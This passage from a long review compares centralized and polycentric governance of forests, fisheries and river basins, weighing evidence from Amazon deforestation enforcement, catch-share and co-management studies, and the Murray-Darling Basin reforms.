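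*Emerging Evidence on the Effectiveness of Tropical Forest Conservation* describes a more encouraging case, studied by Sills and colleagues. Paragominas, a town in the Brazilian Amazon, received support for monitoring forests and changing how people used the land. Forest loss fell, though the reduction was statistically significant in only one of the next five years. The town acted partly under federal pressure. In 2008 the federal government had put it on a list of the worst places for deforestation, which brought more inspections and made it harder for farmers to get credit.

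### Brazil's satellites

The best case for central control of forests is Brazil's campaign against illegal clearing in the Amazon. In 2004 the national space institute, INPE, introduced DETER, a system that searches frequent satellite images for new clearings and alerts the federal environmental agency. The agency's inspectors can fine offenders, seize equipment and ban the use of the land. INPE also measures the total area cleared each year.

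| Year to July | Amazon forest cleared, in square kilometers |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 27,800 |
| 2012 | 4,600 |
| 2018 | 7,500 |
| 2021 | 13,000 |
| 2025 | 5,800 |

Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 83% between 2004 and 2012, over an area too large for any village council to patrol. Enforcement contributed to the decline, but Brazil also created new protected areas and restricted credit, soy traders agreed not to buy from newly cleared land, and crop prices fell for part of the period.

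Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023) used cloud cover to isolate the effect of enforcement on forest clearing. DETER's satellites could not see through clouds, so cloudy years brought fewer alerts and fewer fines for reasons unrelated to how much farmers wanted to clear. Clearing increased where clouds had reduced enforcement, and the researchers found no sign that enforcement merely pushed clearing into neighboring areas. They compared stronger and weaker central enforcement, so their study can't show whether several coordinated authorities would have done better.

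Clearing rose again after 2012, and much faster after Jair Bolsonaro became president in January 2019. His government weakened environmental enforcement and dismissed the head of INPE after a public dispute over deforestation figures. The satellites kept working and most of the laws remained in force, yet by 2021 annual clearing was nearly three times the 2012 level. President Lula da Silva restored enforcement from 2023, and by 2025 clearing had fallen to its lowest level since 2014.

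Whether this counts as resilience depends on whether we measure the rate of clearing or the forest itself. The rate came back down quickly, which suggests that a central government can repair its own failure if it still has the satellites, inspectors and laws. But in the four years to July 2022, the Amazon lost about 45,600 square kilometers of forest, roughly 15,500 more than it would have lost at the 2018 rate, and old forest takes many decades to grow back.

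The shock in this case was a change of policy by the central government, which told inspectors to do less, rather than an outside event such as a drought or a rise in the price of beef. Supporters of polycentric governance can fairly call it a serious weakness that one election can nearly end enforcement. But Brazil was never purely centralized. Its Amazon states had their own environmental agencies, and Norway and Germany suspended payments to a forest protection fund in protest at the government's policies. These other authorities did not prevent the losses. A second authority protects a forest only if it has the power, money and will to act when the first one stops.

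## Fisheries: co-management, central quotas and catch shares

The evidence on fisheries is less direct than the evidence on forests. Satellites can show forest loss, but scientists have to estimate fish stocks from research surveys and from what boats catch and bring in. Fisheries also have a form of governance that the forest studies did not include, the catch share, which is hard to classify as either centralized or polycentric.

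### A thousand tonnes of fish

Suppose 50 boats fish a stock, each landing one tonne a day, and scientists advise that the boats can safely take 1,000 tonnes a year in total. Under a central quota open to all of them, an agency counts the landings and closes the season when the total reaches 1,000 tonnes. The season lasts 20 days, and each boat lands 20 tonnes.

One owner then buys a bigger boat that lands two tonnes a day. The season shortens only slightly, to 19.6 days, and that owner's catch rises to 39 tonnes. The other 49 owners have the same reason to buy. Once they all have bigger boats, the season lasts ten days, each boat lands 20 tonnes again, and every owner has a larger boat to pay for. This competition is called the race to fish. Birkenbach's *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"* gives Alaska's halibut fishery in the early 1990s as the most famous example,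 with seasons so frantic that people called them derbies. The limit can still protect the fish if the agency enforces it, but owners with boats to pay off will press for a higher one.

A catch share is a secure share of the total allowed catch, held by a person, firm or group. If 50 owners each hold 2% of a 1,000-tonne total, each can land 20 tonnes whenever the weather and the price are good, and a bigger boat doesn't raise its owner's limit. When owners may buy and sell their shares, economists call them individual transferable quotas.

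Supporters add that owners become better stewards because a share is worth more when the stock grows. This incentive is weak for an owner acting alone. If one of 50 equal owners gives up a tonne of young fish, and this later adds three tonnes to what the fleet can catch, that owner's 2% of the gain is 60 kilograms. Owners have a much better reason to support a cautious limit on everyone, since together they gain three tonnes for each tonne they give up.

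Under co-management, the agency and a fishers' association might agree on the 1,000-tonne catch limit. The association would then decide who fishes in which bay and report anyone who cheats.

| | Who sets the 1,000 tonnes? | Who divides it? | A common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Central quota** | The agency | Nobody (first come, first served) | The race to fish |
| **Catch shares** | Usually the agency | The agency at first, then often the market | A few firms may buy most of the shares |
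| **Co-management** | The agency and the fishers | Often the fishers' association | Local elites may run the association |

An owner with a 2% share of the catch decides when to fish but makes no rules for anyone else, so the owner is not a center of authority. Fifty such owners under one agency's limit are therefore still governed centrally. A village or cooperative that holds a share is different, because it may set and enforce rules for its members.

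### Do catch shares prevent collapse?

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) provides the most influential evidence for catch shares. It covers 11,135 commercial fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had transferable quotas by 2003. It counts a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was less than 10% of its highest catch up to then. By 2003 about 27% of the world's fisheries met this definition, and the rate among fisheries with catch shares was about half that of the others.

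"Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?" (Costello et al., 2008) compared fisheries that had catch shares with others in similar ecosystems or with related species, though governments had not chosen which fisheries got catch shares at random. Without catch shares, the proportion of collapsed fisheries grew by about half a percentage point a year, and each year under catch shares roughly offset that increase. The paper estimated that if all the fisheries had switched to catch shares in 1970, only 9% would have been collapsed in 2003. This estimate extrapolates from the roughly 1% of fisheries in the sample that had catch shares, many of them in a few places such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia.

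Catches are also a poor measure of the size of a fish stock. If an agency cuts the catch limit by 95% to let a stock rebuild, the fishery counts as collapsed even while the stock is recovering. Costello and colleagues used catches because no global database of fish biomass (the total weight of living fish) existed.

Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, doubted that the earlier study had established causation. Governments may introduce quotas when a fishery is prospering and there is money to share out, or in desperation when it is failing. Using data on about 800 species in 170 national fishing zones, they found that fisheries with and without quotas had followed different trends even before quotas were introduced. After adjusting for this, they estimated that property rights lowered the probability of collapse by around 7–8%. The benefit took about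 a decade to appear and was larger for fast-growing species and in countries with very strong protection of ownership.

As a second test, they used countries' quota systems for forests, water, hunting and pollution to predict which countries would adopt quotas for fish. The result also pointed to a benefit, but it is convincing only if countries that favor quotas don't also manage their fish better in other ways. Most of the studies of actual biomass that Isaksen and Richter review found little or no average effect, though some found that catch shares made fishing less erratic. One found that transferable quotas helped overfished stocks but not healthy ones.

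The most serious problem for the argument about central authority is that the comparison fisheries lacked a total catch limit. Every fishery with catch shares has a limit to divide, while most of the world's stocks, according to Isaksen and Richter, are still open to anyone. The 2008 study therefore could not separate the effect of dividing the limit from the effect of having one, and some of the apparent success of catch shares may be due to the agency that set the limit.

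Birkenbach and two colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of dividing the catch into shares. They compared 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with similar fisheries that did not switch at the same time. On average, fishers with catch shares took about a month longer to land 80% of the year's catch. The season became shorter in a few fisheries, apparently because fishers hurried through low-priced species to leave more time for valuable ones. This is good evidence that catch shares slow the race to fish, but the study did not measure how many fish were left.

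### Who ends up with the shares

Transferable shares tend to end up with fewer owners. Suppose one of the 50 equal owners in the imaginary fishery buys out 29 others. That firm then holds 60% of the quota, and the remaining 20 owners hold 2% each. By the concentration measure used for the aquifer budgets, the fishery now has the equivalent of about 2.7 equal owners.

Concentrating the quota under one owner may be efficient if 50 boats were more than the stock could support. But crews lose their jobs, and the agency now faces one very powerful owner when it sets the catch limit. According to Birkenbach, the industry consolidated in New England, whose groundfish fishery (cod, haddock and similar species) switched to catch shares in 2010. The Pacific groundfish program has rules to prevent such consolidation. Concentration can also make cheating more damaging. Carlos Rafael, who owned one of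 New England's largest fleets, pleaded guilty in 2017 to misreporting fish with tight limits as other species.

Isaksen and Richter note that fewer owners may find it easier to cooperate, but they also cite the concern that fishers who lease their quota from "absentee landlords" have less reason to look after the stock. The government could instead keep the rights and lease them for a limited time. In *Private Property and the Power of Magical Thinking*, Bollier reports that several critics argue leases work as well as permanent rights without giving public property to the biggest catchers. The public would collect more of the money, but a firm whose lease ends next year gains little from a larger stock in ten years unless it expects to renew.

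### Co-management from reefs to harbors

*Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries* (Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo, 2011), the broadest study of co-management, examined 130 co-managed fisheries in 44 countries for features associated with ecological, social and economic success. Strong leadership ranked first, followed by individual or community quotas, social cohesion and protected areas. Because every fishery in the sample was co-managed, the study can't show that co-management works better than a central quota. Its cases also came largely from published work, which may favor successes, and observers may be quicker to see strong leadership where a fishery has done well. The importance of quotas suggests that catch shares and co-management can work together, and some fisheries have both.

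In *Comanagement of coral reef social-ecological systems*, Cinner, McClanahan and colleagues (2012) studied 42 co-managed reef fisheries in Kenya, Tanzania, Madagascar, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea, interviewed more than 1,000 people, and sent divers to count fish. They compared 27 of these sites with data on other reefs from parallel studies in the same countries.

| | Sites | Fish, in kilograms per hectare | 95% range |
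|---|---|---|---|
| No local management | 26 | 177 | 116–261 |
| Co-managed | 27 | 350 | 265–450 |
| Closed to fishing | 16 | 619 | 417–818 |

Co-managed reefs had about twice as many fish by weight as reefs without local management. Some of the difference may have existed before co-management began, because people may be more willing to organize around a reef worth protecting. The comparison reefs were also open to anyone, so this is evidence that co-management is better than very little management, but it doesn't compare co-management with a central quota that an agency enforces.

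Among the 42 fisheries, Ostrom's design principles were strongly related to compliance and livelihoods but had little relation to the amount of fish, for which market access and dependence on the sea mattered more. As Cinner and colleagues point out, people can organize very effectively to exploit a resource. More than half of the fishers thought co-management had benefited them. Wealthier fishers were more likely to think so, though there was no evidence that co-management harmed the poor.

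Compliance was lowest where a community had exclusive rights to its fishing ground. Some people said that marriages had made it unclear who belonged to the community. Others said that intruders came in motorboats and were gone by the time anyone had paddled out to confront them.

Carlisle found that residents of Ngarchelong, one of the two states of Palau's Northern Reef, flexibly apply their customary rules about who may fish. This helps them get material support from community members who have moved away, and it keeps social ties strong. A catch-share program would need a fixed list of holders, which could cut some of those people off. Carlisle tested the reef's polycentric system mainly for the three benefits in his and Gruby's model, so we can infer little from its disappointing results about whether a different regime would have left more fish.

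### Lobsters in Maine and Nova Scotia

Maine and southwest Nova Scotia offer a closer comparison, because fishers in neighboring waters catch the same species under different governments. *Weak feedbacks, governance mismatches, and the robustness of social-ecological systems* (Barnett and Anderies, 2014) revisits Port Lameron, a Nova Scotia harbor from Ostrom's 1990 book. Ostrom considered the harbor's self-governance fragile because the Canadian government did not recognize the fishers' right to make rules. Maine recognized that right in a 1995 law that divided its coast into zones, each with an elected council that can propose trap limits for fishers to vote on.

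The comparison favors shared authority, but the lobster evidence isn't conclusive. Nova Scotia's catches reached record levels in the 2010s even though its governance had weakened, and the same Maine communities that protected their lobsters depleted their sea urchins and groundfish. Fishers who throw back an egg-bearing lobster have some hope of catching her again, which is much less likely with a cod.

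Warming water is a better test of resilience. *Climate vulnerability and resilience in the most valuable North American fishery* (Le Bris and colleagues, 2018) compared the Gulf of Maine, where lobsters multiplied between 1985 and 2014, with southern New England, where they declined steeply. Much of the difference arose because the southern waters became too warm. But Maine had also long protected large lobsters and egg-bearing females, through state law and through fishers who cut a notch in a female's tail so that others would release her. In the researchers' model, the Gulf's population would have grown less than half as much without these protections.

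Fishers with a strong voice in making the rules can also use it to put off limits on their catch, as happened recently in Maine. By 2023, survey counts of young lobsters had fallen far enough to trigger a larger minimum catch size under an interstate plan. Fishers objected, Maine refused in January 2025 to adopt the change, and the interstate commission later repealed it.

### Northern cod

The collapse of the cod stock off Newfoundland is the best-known failure of central fisheries management, but the stock had nearly collapsed once before under a different regime. In the 1960s fleets from many countries fished it, and the catch peaked at 800,000 tonnes in 1968, according to the Government of Canada. Catch limits began in 1973 but at first did not restrict any fleet. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium* explains that the international commission in charge had overestimated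 the stock. Between 1962 and 1977 the harvestable biomass fell by 82%.

Canada took control in 1977, when it extended its fishing zone to 200 miles. The stock and the Canadian fleet both grew until the mid-1980s. From 1982 the government gave the large offshore companies their own allocations, an early form of catch share. The stock then collapsed, and in July 1992 the government closed the commercial fishery.

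Inshore fishers were among the first to notice the decline in cod. Oceans North's *Twenty-seven years after the cod collapse, we still haven't learned our lesson* (2019) recounts that their catches fell year after year although they fished harder. Offshore boats still did well because they were following the remaining cod into a smaller area farther south. Research surveys showed dramatic drops from 1987, and two expert panels recommended serious cuts. The government had the power to act for the whole stock, which is the main attraction of central authority, but it mostly ignored this advice, chiefly because it feared the effects on jobs and communities.

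A Canadian House of Commons committee concluded in *Northern cod* that overfishing caused the cod collapse and that mismanagement was the major factor in the overfishing. Some scientists give more weight to environmental change. The Independent's *Who Took the Fish from the Goddamn Water?* describes a continuing dispute over the final crash, in which George Rose and Carl Walters argued in 2019 that the fisheries department had underestimated the role of fishing.

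The collapse is strong evidence against relying on a single authority to act on its own warnings. It is weaker evidence for dividing authority, because the earlier multi-country regime also nearly destroyed the stock. Secure shares did not save the cod either, because shareholders can still overfish when the total catch limit is too high. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*, the commercial fishery reopened in 2024 with a limit of 18,000 tonnes, about 2% of the 1968 catch. Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Northern cod quota controversy* reports that Canada later doubled the limit and that experts again disagreed.

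### Management by any name

Many other stocks have done better than cod. Hilborn, Amoroso and colleagues (2020), in *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status*, assembled trends for scientifically assessed stocks, which supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached their targets. Compared with these stocks, fish in regions with less-developed management were caught at three times the rate and were half as abundant.

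The regions compared also differ in wealth. Stock assessments are expensive, and Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Fish populations around the world are improving* (2020) acknowledges that the database has very little from Africa and Asia. More importantly, the study compared how much management a region had, not who was in charge of it. A central agency and a co-managed fishery could both have good surveys, strict limits and regular inspections. The result fits the view that the capacity to manage a fishery matters more than the form of governance.

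The recovery is less certain than it first appeared, because an average across stocks can hide depleted ones. If one stock is at three times its target and two are at half of theirs, the average is a third above target even though two of the three are depleted. Britten, Duarte and Worm tried ten reasonable ways of summarizing the global data in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain* (2021), and six showed a recovery. They estimate that up to 48% of the assessed stocks were still below their biomass targets in 2016.

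### When the fish cross a border

A national agency can't set a 1,000-tonne catch limit alone if the fish swim through the waters of three countries. Each government might accept the scientists' limit and still claim 40% of it as its fair share, and together they would catch 1,200 tonnes.

Something like this has happened to mackerel in the northeast Atlantic. In the 2000s the fish spread into Icelandic waters, probably in part because the sea was warming, and Iceland's catch rose from almost nothing to more than 100,000 tonnes by 2008. The countries that fish the stock have repeatedly failed to agree on how to divide the catch, and their separate limits have added up to more than scientists advised. In 2025 the international council that advises them recommended a 70% cut for 2026. Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands then agreed, without the European Union, to cut the total by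 about half. Iceland and Norway both divide their national quotas among their own boats, but that doesn't settle each country's share.

Pacific island countries have coordinated better over tuna. Palau and seven other countries limit the number of days large net-fishing boats may work in their waters, divide the days among themselves and sell them to fishing companies. The region's main tuna stocks are not overfished, though the agreement isn't the only reason, because skipjack, the most important species, breeds quickly.

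Warming can also overwhelm a fishery managed almost entirely as advisers would recommend. Snow crab in Alaska's Bering Sea had regular scientific surveys, a total limit that the state set under a federal plan, and catch shares from 2005. After a marine heatwave in 2018 and 2019, more than 10 billion crabs disappeared, probably because many starved. Managers could not have prevented the heatwave by dividing the quota differently, but they could decide how quickly to stop fishing. They cut the limit by almost 90% in 2021, when the survey revealed the collapse, and closed the fishery the next year. They reopened it in 2024 with about a tenth of the 2020 limit. The northern cod fishery, by contrast, closed five years after surveys first showed dramatic drops.

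## River basins and the cost of coordinating many authorities

Studies of aquifers, canals, forests and fisheries seldom compare polycentric regimes directly with centralized ones, but a few studies of river basins do. They find that dispersed authority usually works well where the authorities coordinate and have enough money, staff and knowledge. However, they include few centralized regimes with the same advantages, and they don't measure what the coordination cost.

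### Twenty-seven basins on a grid

Claudia Pahl-Wostl and Christian Knieper's *The Capacity of Water Governance to Deal with the Climate Change Adaptation Challenge* (2014) compares 27 national river basins. Where a river crosses a border, each case covers only one country's part. The paper places each basin on a grid by how widely power was distributed and how well the authorities coordinated. The corners of the grid match the four ways of governing the ten farms' aquifer: polycentric, fragmented, centralized with coordination, and centralized without it.

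This study measured performance as the capacity to adapt to climate change. Regional experts supplied the data through a questionnaire with 81 indicators, according to *Comparative case study analysis* by Pahl-Wostl, Basurto and Villamayor-Tomas. The researchers combined the indicators into scores for the distribution of power, coordination between levels of government, coordination across sectors, and adaptive capacity.

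They then used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA). In this method, researchers score each basin from 0 to 1 on each condition, and a score above 0.5 means the basin has the condition. They group the basins that have the same combination of conditions and keep the combinations where nearly all the basins did well. Then they drop any condition that makes no difference. If coordinated basins do well whether they are rich or poor, for example, wealth drops out. The result is one or more "pathways" to success.

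Two numbers describe how good a pathway is. Consistency is the share of basins following the pathway that succeeded, and coverage is the share of all successful basins that followed it. If ten basins follow a pathway and nine of them succeed, its consistency is 90%. If another nine basins succeed without following it, its coverage is 50%. Published figures differ a little from these simple counts because basins can have partial scores.

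Features of polycentric governance best explained high adaptive capacity, while features of fragmented and centralized regimes appeared in the pathways to low capacity. Whether formal institutions worked in practice also mattered, especially in explaining low capacity. Pahl-Wostl, Lebel and colleagues (2012), in *From applying panaceas to mastering complexity*, had already reached a similar conclusion about polycentric governance from 29 basins. Both studies used data from the same European project, Twin2Go, so they are not independent.

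### What the experts scored

According to Twin2Go's *Final Publishable Summary Report* (2011), more than a hundred experts took part in workshops or supplied information between March and June 2010. That is only three or four per basin. The experts scored governance and performance in the same questionnaire, usually by choosing from preset values. The project team later adjusted the data to make the basins more comparable.

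This procedure can create an association where none exists. Suppose that coordination and adaptive capacity are unrelated, and that each varies between basins with a standard deviation of one point. If the experts' general opinion of a basin varies by the same amount and raises or lowers both scores equally, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.5. Some participants came from governments and river basin organizations, so they may have been judging their own work.

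Another problem is how the researchers measured polycentric governance. Knieper and Pahl-Wostl (2016) list the indicators in *A Comparative Analysis of Water Governance, Water Management, and Environmental Performance* and say they combined them in the same way as in 2014. One of the three indicators for the distribution of power is "technical capacity and economies of scale", which makes up a quarter of that score. A basin could therefore count as more polycentric partly because its authorities were technically competent. This makes it harder to separate the benefits of dispersed power from those of capacity.

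Adaptive capacity is also only the potential to adapt. The experts gave their scores at one point in time, so the results can't show whether polycentric basins lost less water in a drought or recovered faster.

### Rich countries and crowded rivers

Knieper and Pahl-Wostl's 2016 study used nearly the same basins but added international data on income, corruption and how heavily people used each river. Polycentric governance, high income and little corruption together led to good water management, meaning good monitoring of the water, an understanding of the groundwater and a response to pollution. All six basins with this combination were in Europe or North America. An undated presentation by Pahl-Wostl, *Water Governance in the Face of Global Change*, reports that low corruption mattered more than income for performance.

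Good management was not reliably associated with a healthy river. None of the eight basins under light human pressure had good management, yet seven were in good condition, compared with nine of the other 21 basins. The Okavango in Namibia and the Inner Niger Delta in Mali were in good condition mainly because people had put less pressure on them. Knieper and Pahl-Wostl therefore recommend judging governance by how much a river improves or deteriorates, accounting for the pressure on it.

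Spain's Upper Guadiana is one of the six basins with polycentric governance and good management, but its environment was not in good condition. A later comparison of water governance around the world, using a different source, classed the basin's attempt to control groundwater pumping as a failure.

### Three pathways in 41 cases

That later comparison, *Successful water governance pathways across problem contexts* (Bilalova, Jager and colleagues, 2025), covers 41 cases, 20 about farmers pumping too much groundwater and 21 about the pollution of rivers and lakes. A case counts as a success if the original study reported that governance had reduced the problem. The methods section gives 18 successes, but the results and the case data give 17.

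The researchers considered the type of problem and six features of governance. One feature was capacity, meaning the money, staff and knowledge to carry out policies. Another was fit, meaning that institutions matched the scale and timing of the problem. The other four were coordination, decentralization, participation by people outside government, and adaptiveness, meaning flexible decisions that draw on scientific and local knowledge. The researchers found three pathways to success, all of which included capacity.

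| What the pathway combines with capacity | Type of problem | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| No decentralization | Pollution | 2 |
| Participation and adaptiveness | Pollution | 7 |
| Decentralization, fit, coordination and adaptiveness | Either | 9 |

Four cases follow both the second and third pathways, so the three pathways together account for 14 of the 17 successes. Their overall consistency is 0.98 and coverage is 0.67.

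The first pathway is based on Singapore and the Tlaxcala Atoyac sub-basin in Mexico. In Tlaxcala, a hierarchical system with enough money built plants to treat municipal wastewater. The data also include the same sub-basin as a failure, under a decentralized arrangement that lacked capacity. This is weak evidence against Morrison and colleagues' suggestion that decentralized governance is better suited to pollution from a known pipe than to more disputed problems. The St. Lawrence River in Canada, which factories, towns and farms all polluted, recovered with broad participation.

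Seven conditions can combine in 128 ways, and the 41 cases cover only 21 of them. To simplify the results, the researchers had to make assumptions about some of the unobserved combinations. Without these assumptions, for instance, Singapore and Tlaxcala, which differed in both coordination and adaptiveness, would have been two separate pathways with one case each.

### Comparing the regimes directly

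For a simpler comparison, the table uses the published data to show how many cases succeeded under each kind of regime. A feature counts as present if its score is above 0.5.

| | With capacity | Without capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decentralized and coordinated** | 10 of 11 | 2 of 4 | 12 of 15 |
| **Decentralized but not coordinated** | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 15 |
| **Centralized and coordinated** | 1 of 1 | No cases | 1 of 1 |
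| **Centralized but not coordinated** | 1 of 1 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 10 |

Decentralized regimes succeeded four times as often when they were coordinated. Half of the decentralized cases lacked coordination, which fits Pahl-Wostl's observation that efforts to decentralize often produce fragmentation rather than polycentric governance. Capacity made an even bigger difference, with success in 15 of the 18 cases that had it and 2 of the 23 that lacked it.

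Only two of the 11 centralized regimes succeeded, and they were the only two with adequate capacity. The data therefore show that weak central governments tend to fail, but two cases are far too few to tell whether a capable central authority does worse than several capable authorities that coordinate.

Even the cells with more cases call for some caution. The label "decentralized" covers any substantial transfer of authority to lower levels, whether or not the local bodies could resist the center. The scoring also counted regimes as decentralized if they were so only "to some extent", a rating that was too low to count for capacity, so many mixed regimes probably count as decentralized.

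Bilalova and colleagues chose the cases with the most complete data, which may favor places that researchers found interesting. Authors who considered a program successful may also have been more likely to describe it as well funded and well coordinated. Success meant that a water problem had improved, whether or not the regime had withstood a shock.

### Forty-five pairs or ten links

If coordination matters this much, so does the effort it takes. Among *n* bodies, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. A hub, such as a basin council or a shared data office, can replace the links between pairs with one link to each body.

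| Bodies | Possible pairs | Links through a separate hub |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 |

Suppose each link between two bodies, or between a body and a central hub, costs $1,000 a year in meetings and paperwork, and running the hub costs another $200,000. Ten bodies would pay $45,000 for direct links with one another and $210,000 to use the hub. A hundred bodies would pay $4.95 million for direct links and $300,000 to use the hub. On these figures, the hub becomes cheaper once there are 22 bodies.

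Authorities in a real basin rarely all need to deal with one another. A town may have to coordinate only with its neighbors and the next town upstream, in which case the work of coordinating grows roughly in proportion to the number of towns. The 20 members of the West Basin Water Association, near Los Angeles, shared their pumping figures through the association, so they avoided most of the 190 possible relationships between pairs of members.

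A hub makes it easier for authorities to exchange information but doesn't make them agree. If each authority has a 95% chance of accepting a plan, independently of the others, ten will all accept it about 60% of the time, and a hundred only 0.6% of the time. West Basin's pumpers reduced this problem by not waiting for everyone to sign.

A hub can also bring back some of the risks of central authority, because one bad estimate of the river's flow could mislead every member.

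Coordination problems may come from incompatible ways of governing as well as from the number of links between authorities, as Lukat, Lenschow and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Governance towards coordination for water resources management*. For example, a farm ministry that issues orders may struggle to deal with a network of towns that relies on voluntary agreement, even if they meet every month. The editorial *Pathways towards enhanced capacity in water governance* (Pahl-Wostl, Dombrowsky and colleagues, 2023) observed that coordination problems persist despite many attempts to make water management more integrated.

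### Who pays for the meetings

The higher transaction costs that Baldwin and colleagues found in their review are a greater burden for small authorities. Suppose taking part in five forums requires 100 working days a year. That is almost a quarter of the working time of a town's two water officials, but only about 0.2% for a ministry with 200 officials.

For *Transaction Costs and the Perceived Effectiveness of Complex Institutional Systems* (2017), Lubell, Mewhirter and colleagues surveyed people involved in governing three water systems: Tampa Bay in Florida, the Sacramento–San Joaquin delta in California and the Paraná delta in Argentina. They expected participants to consider an institution effective when the benefits of solving shared problems exceeded the cost of reaching agreements. They also expected this cost to depend on conflict, how people took part, their political and scientific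 knowledge, and their resources.

The importance of these factors varied among the three places. Explaining the science better might therefore make agreement easier in one delta but do little in another where conflict is the main obstacle. The survey recorded participants' opinions of the institutions, which may not match what happened to the water.

Mewhirter and McLaughlin (2021) point out that forums do well when participants think attending is a good use of their limited resources. If the small town's two officials decide it is not worth attending, they may stop coming. The forum could then become quicker and more popular with its remaining members because people with objections no longer take part.

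### Fast decisions and slow rivers

The European Union's Water Framework Directive, adopted in 2000, encourages governments to involve interested parties in drawing up river basin plans. In *Shifting Troubles*, Roggero (2013) studied how such involvement affects costs in four participatory processes in watershed governance. He distinguished the cost of making a decision from the cost of carrying it out, including monitoring and enforcement.

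In Roggero's model, people in a meeting argue until their views are close enough for a decision. By then their views may have moved away from those of the groups they came from, whose other members haven't heard the arguments and may resist the plan. Inviting fewer people makes a decision easier to reach but leaves more people to persuade or compel afterwards. All four processes seemed designed to reduce the effort of making decisions, and the controversies in each seemed to center on implementation. This fits the model, but the evidence is qualitative and doesn't measure the total effort involved in any of the four.

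The directive has been slow to produce results. It aimed to bring waters into good condition by 2015, though it lets governments extend the deadline, in many cases to 2027. Knieper and Pahl-Wostl cite a European Environment Agency estimate that only 53% of surface waters would reach good ecological status by 2015. The agency later reported that about 37% had good or better status in 2021. A river can miss the standard on a single measure, so these figures may hide some improvement.

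Coordination explains at most part of the delay. Farms still pollute many rivers, and engineers straightened or dammed others long before the directive existed. To show that the number of authorities caused the delay, a study would have to compare basins with similar pollution and funding but different numbers of authorities.

### Central rule has costs too

Supporters of polycentric governance can reply that a central authority avoids some meetings but has to put effort into gathering information and enforcing rules. It may need to send inspectors to learn what local officials already know, and people who had no say in a rule may be less willing to obey it.

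Suppose a central agency spends $100,000 drawing up a basin plan and $900,000 a year enforcing it. A group of towns spends $500,000 negotiating a similar plan but only $300,000 a year enforcing it, because residents accept it and report violations. After one year the towns have spent $800,000 and the agency $1 million. Comparing only the cost of making the plans would make the towns' plan look five times as expensive. Different figures could just as easily favor the agency, especially if the towns had to renegotiate every year.

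None of these river basin studies measures both kinds of cost under both kinds of regime. The closest evidence is two sets of cost figures from other settings, and neither isolates the cost of coordination. The figures for Himalayan forests leave out the time council members spent in meetings, while Blomquist's figures for southern California include the cost of refilling aquifers and keeping seawater out of them.

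## Central intervention after crisis in the Murray-Darling Basin and California

During severe droughts, Australia's federal government and the state of California each took new powers over water that lower governments or landowners had controlled. Scholars call this recentralization. It may mean that divided authority failed, or that a layered system adapted because a higher level supplied what the lower ones lacked.

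Before central intervention, the governments of the Murray-Darling Basin had shared its rivers under an agreement for most of a century, while in most of California nobody limited how much groundwater landowners pumped.

### From an interstate agreement to a federal limit

The Murray-Darling, Australia's largest river system, extends over four states and the Australian Capital Territory and supports nearly half of the country's irrigated farm production. The Productivity Commission's *Murray–Darling Basin Plan* (2023), an official review, traces the governments' water-sharing agreement to 1914. The arrangement was polycentric by the 1961 definition, because each state had its own powers over water and the governments negotiated in a common council, where major decisions needed unanimous consent.

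In 1995, after an audit showed that users were still taking more water each year, the council capped diversions at roughly what the dams, pumps and farms of 1993–94 would have used. The cap shows that independent governments could agree on a limit, but it mostly held water use at a level already too high for the rivers.

The Millennium Drought, which lasted from the late 1990s to 2009, brought record low flows into the Murray. In January 2007 the prime minister, John Howard, offered A$10 billion for water reform and asked the states to hand over their powers. Victoria refused, so the federal parliament passed the Water Act 2007 relying largely on powers it already had. The next year all the basin states agreed to transfer some of their powers, and a new federal body, the Murray-Darling Basin Authority, took over the work of the old interstate commission.

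The authority's 2012 Basin Plan limits how much water users may take from the whole basin and from each valley. To meet those limits, the governments agreed to recover 2,750 gigalitres a year for the environment, about 20% of what users had been taking. (A gigalitre is a billion litres, or about 811 acre-feet.) Heavy rain had ended the drought two years earlier, so the plan came too late to help the rivers through the crisis that prompted it.

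### Weak enforcement and late plans

Under the Basin Plan, the states write the detailed water plans for their own valleys and enforce most of the rules. In 2017 journalists reported that irrigators in New South Wales had been stealing water while the state did little to stop them. The federal government created an Inspector-General of Water Compliance in 2021, partly in response.

A South Australian royal commission concluded in 2019 that the federal authority had acted unlawfully when it "completely ignored" climate change projections in setting the limits, according to SBS News' *Royal commission finds Murray-Darling Basin Authority 'acted unlawfully'*. The authority rejected this. The inquiry was not neutral, since South Australia is at the downstream end of the basin and gains from stricter limits. Still, an error in a basin-wide limit affects every valley, and the public heard about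 this one partly because a state had the independence to investigate a federal body.

New South Wales should have had 20 water plans in place by 2019, but ten were still missing at the end of 2023. The Water Act lets the federal government have a plan written for a state that fails to produce one, but the government had not used this power.

### Water recovered against the targets

In 2018 the governments reduced the target for water to be recovered from existing users from 2,750 gigalitres to 2,075. They removed 70 gigalitres in the northern basin in return for a promise of other environmental measures, and another 605 because the states had proposed engineering works and rule changes that, according to the authority's modeling, would do as much for the environment with less water. The plan also has a separate target of 450 gigalitres for further environmental improvements.

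| | Target, in gigalitres a year | Progress by mid-2023 | Later progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main recovery from users | 2,075 | 2,029 (98%) | 2,069 in 2025 (over 99%) |
| Offset from works and rule changes | 605 | 290 (48%) | 290 in 2025 (48%) |
| Additional water | 450 | 26 (6%) | About 383 in mid-2026 (85%) |

The 2023 figures come from the Productivity Commission, which notes that governments recovered more than half of the surface water before finalizing the Basin Plan. The 2025 figure for the main target comes from The Conversation's *The Murray–Darling Basin Plan Evaluation is out* (2025), and the offset figure comes from the Parliament of Australia's *Murray–Darling Basin water recovery*. The 85% figure comes from a federal announcement, as quoted by a farmers' group in Shepparton News.

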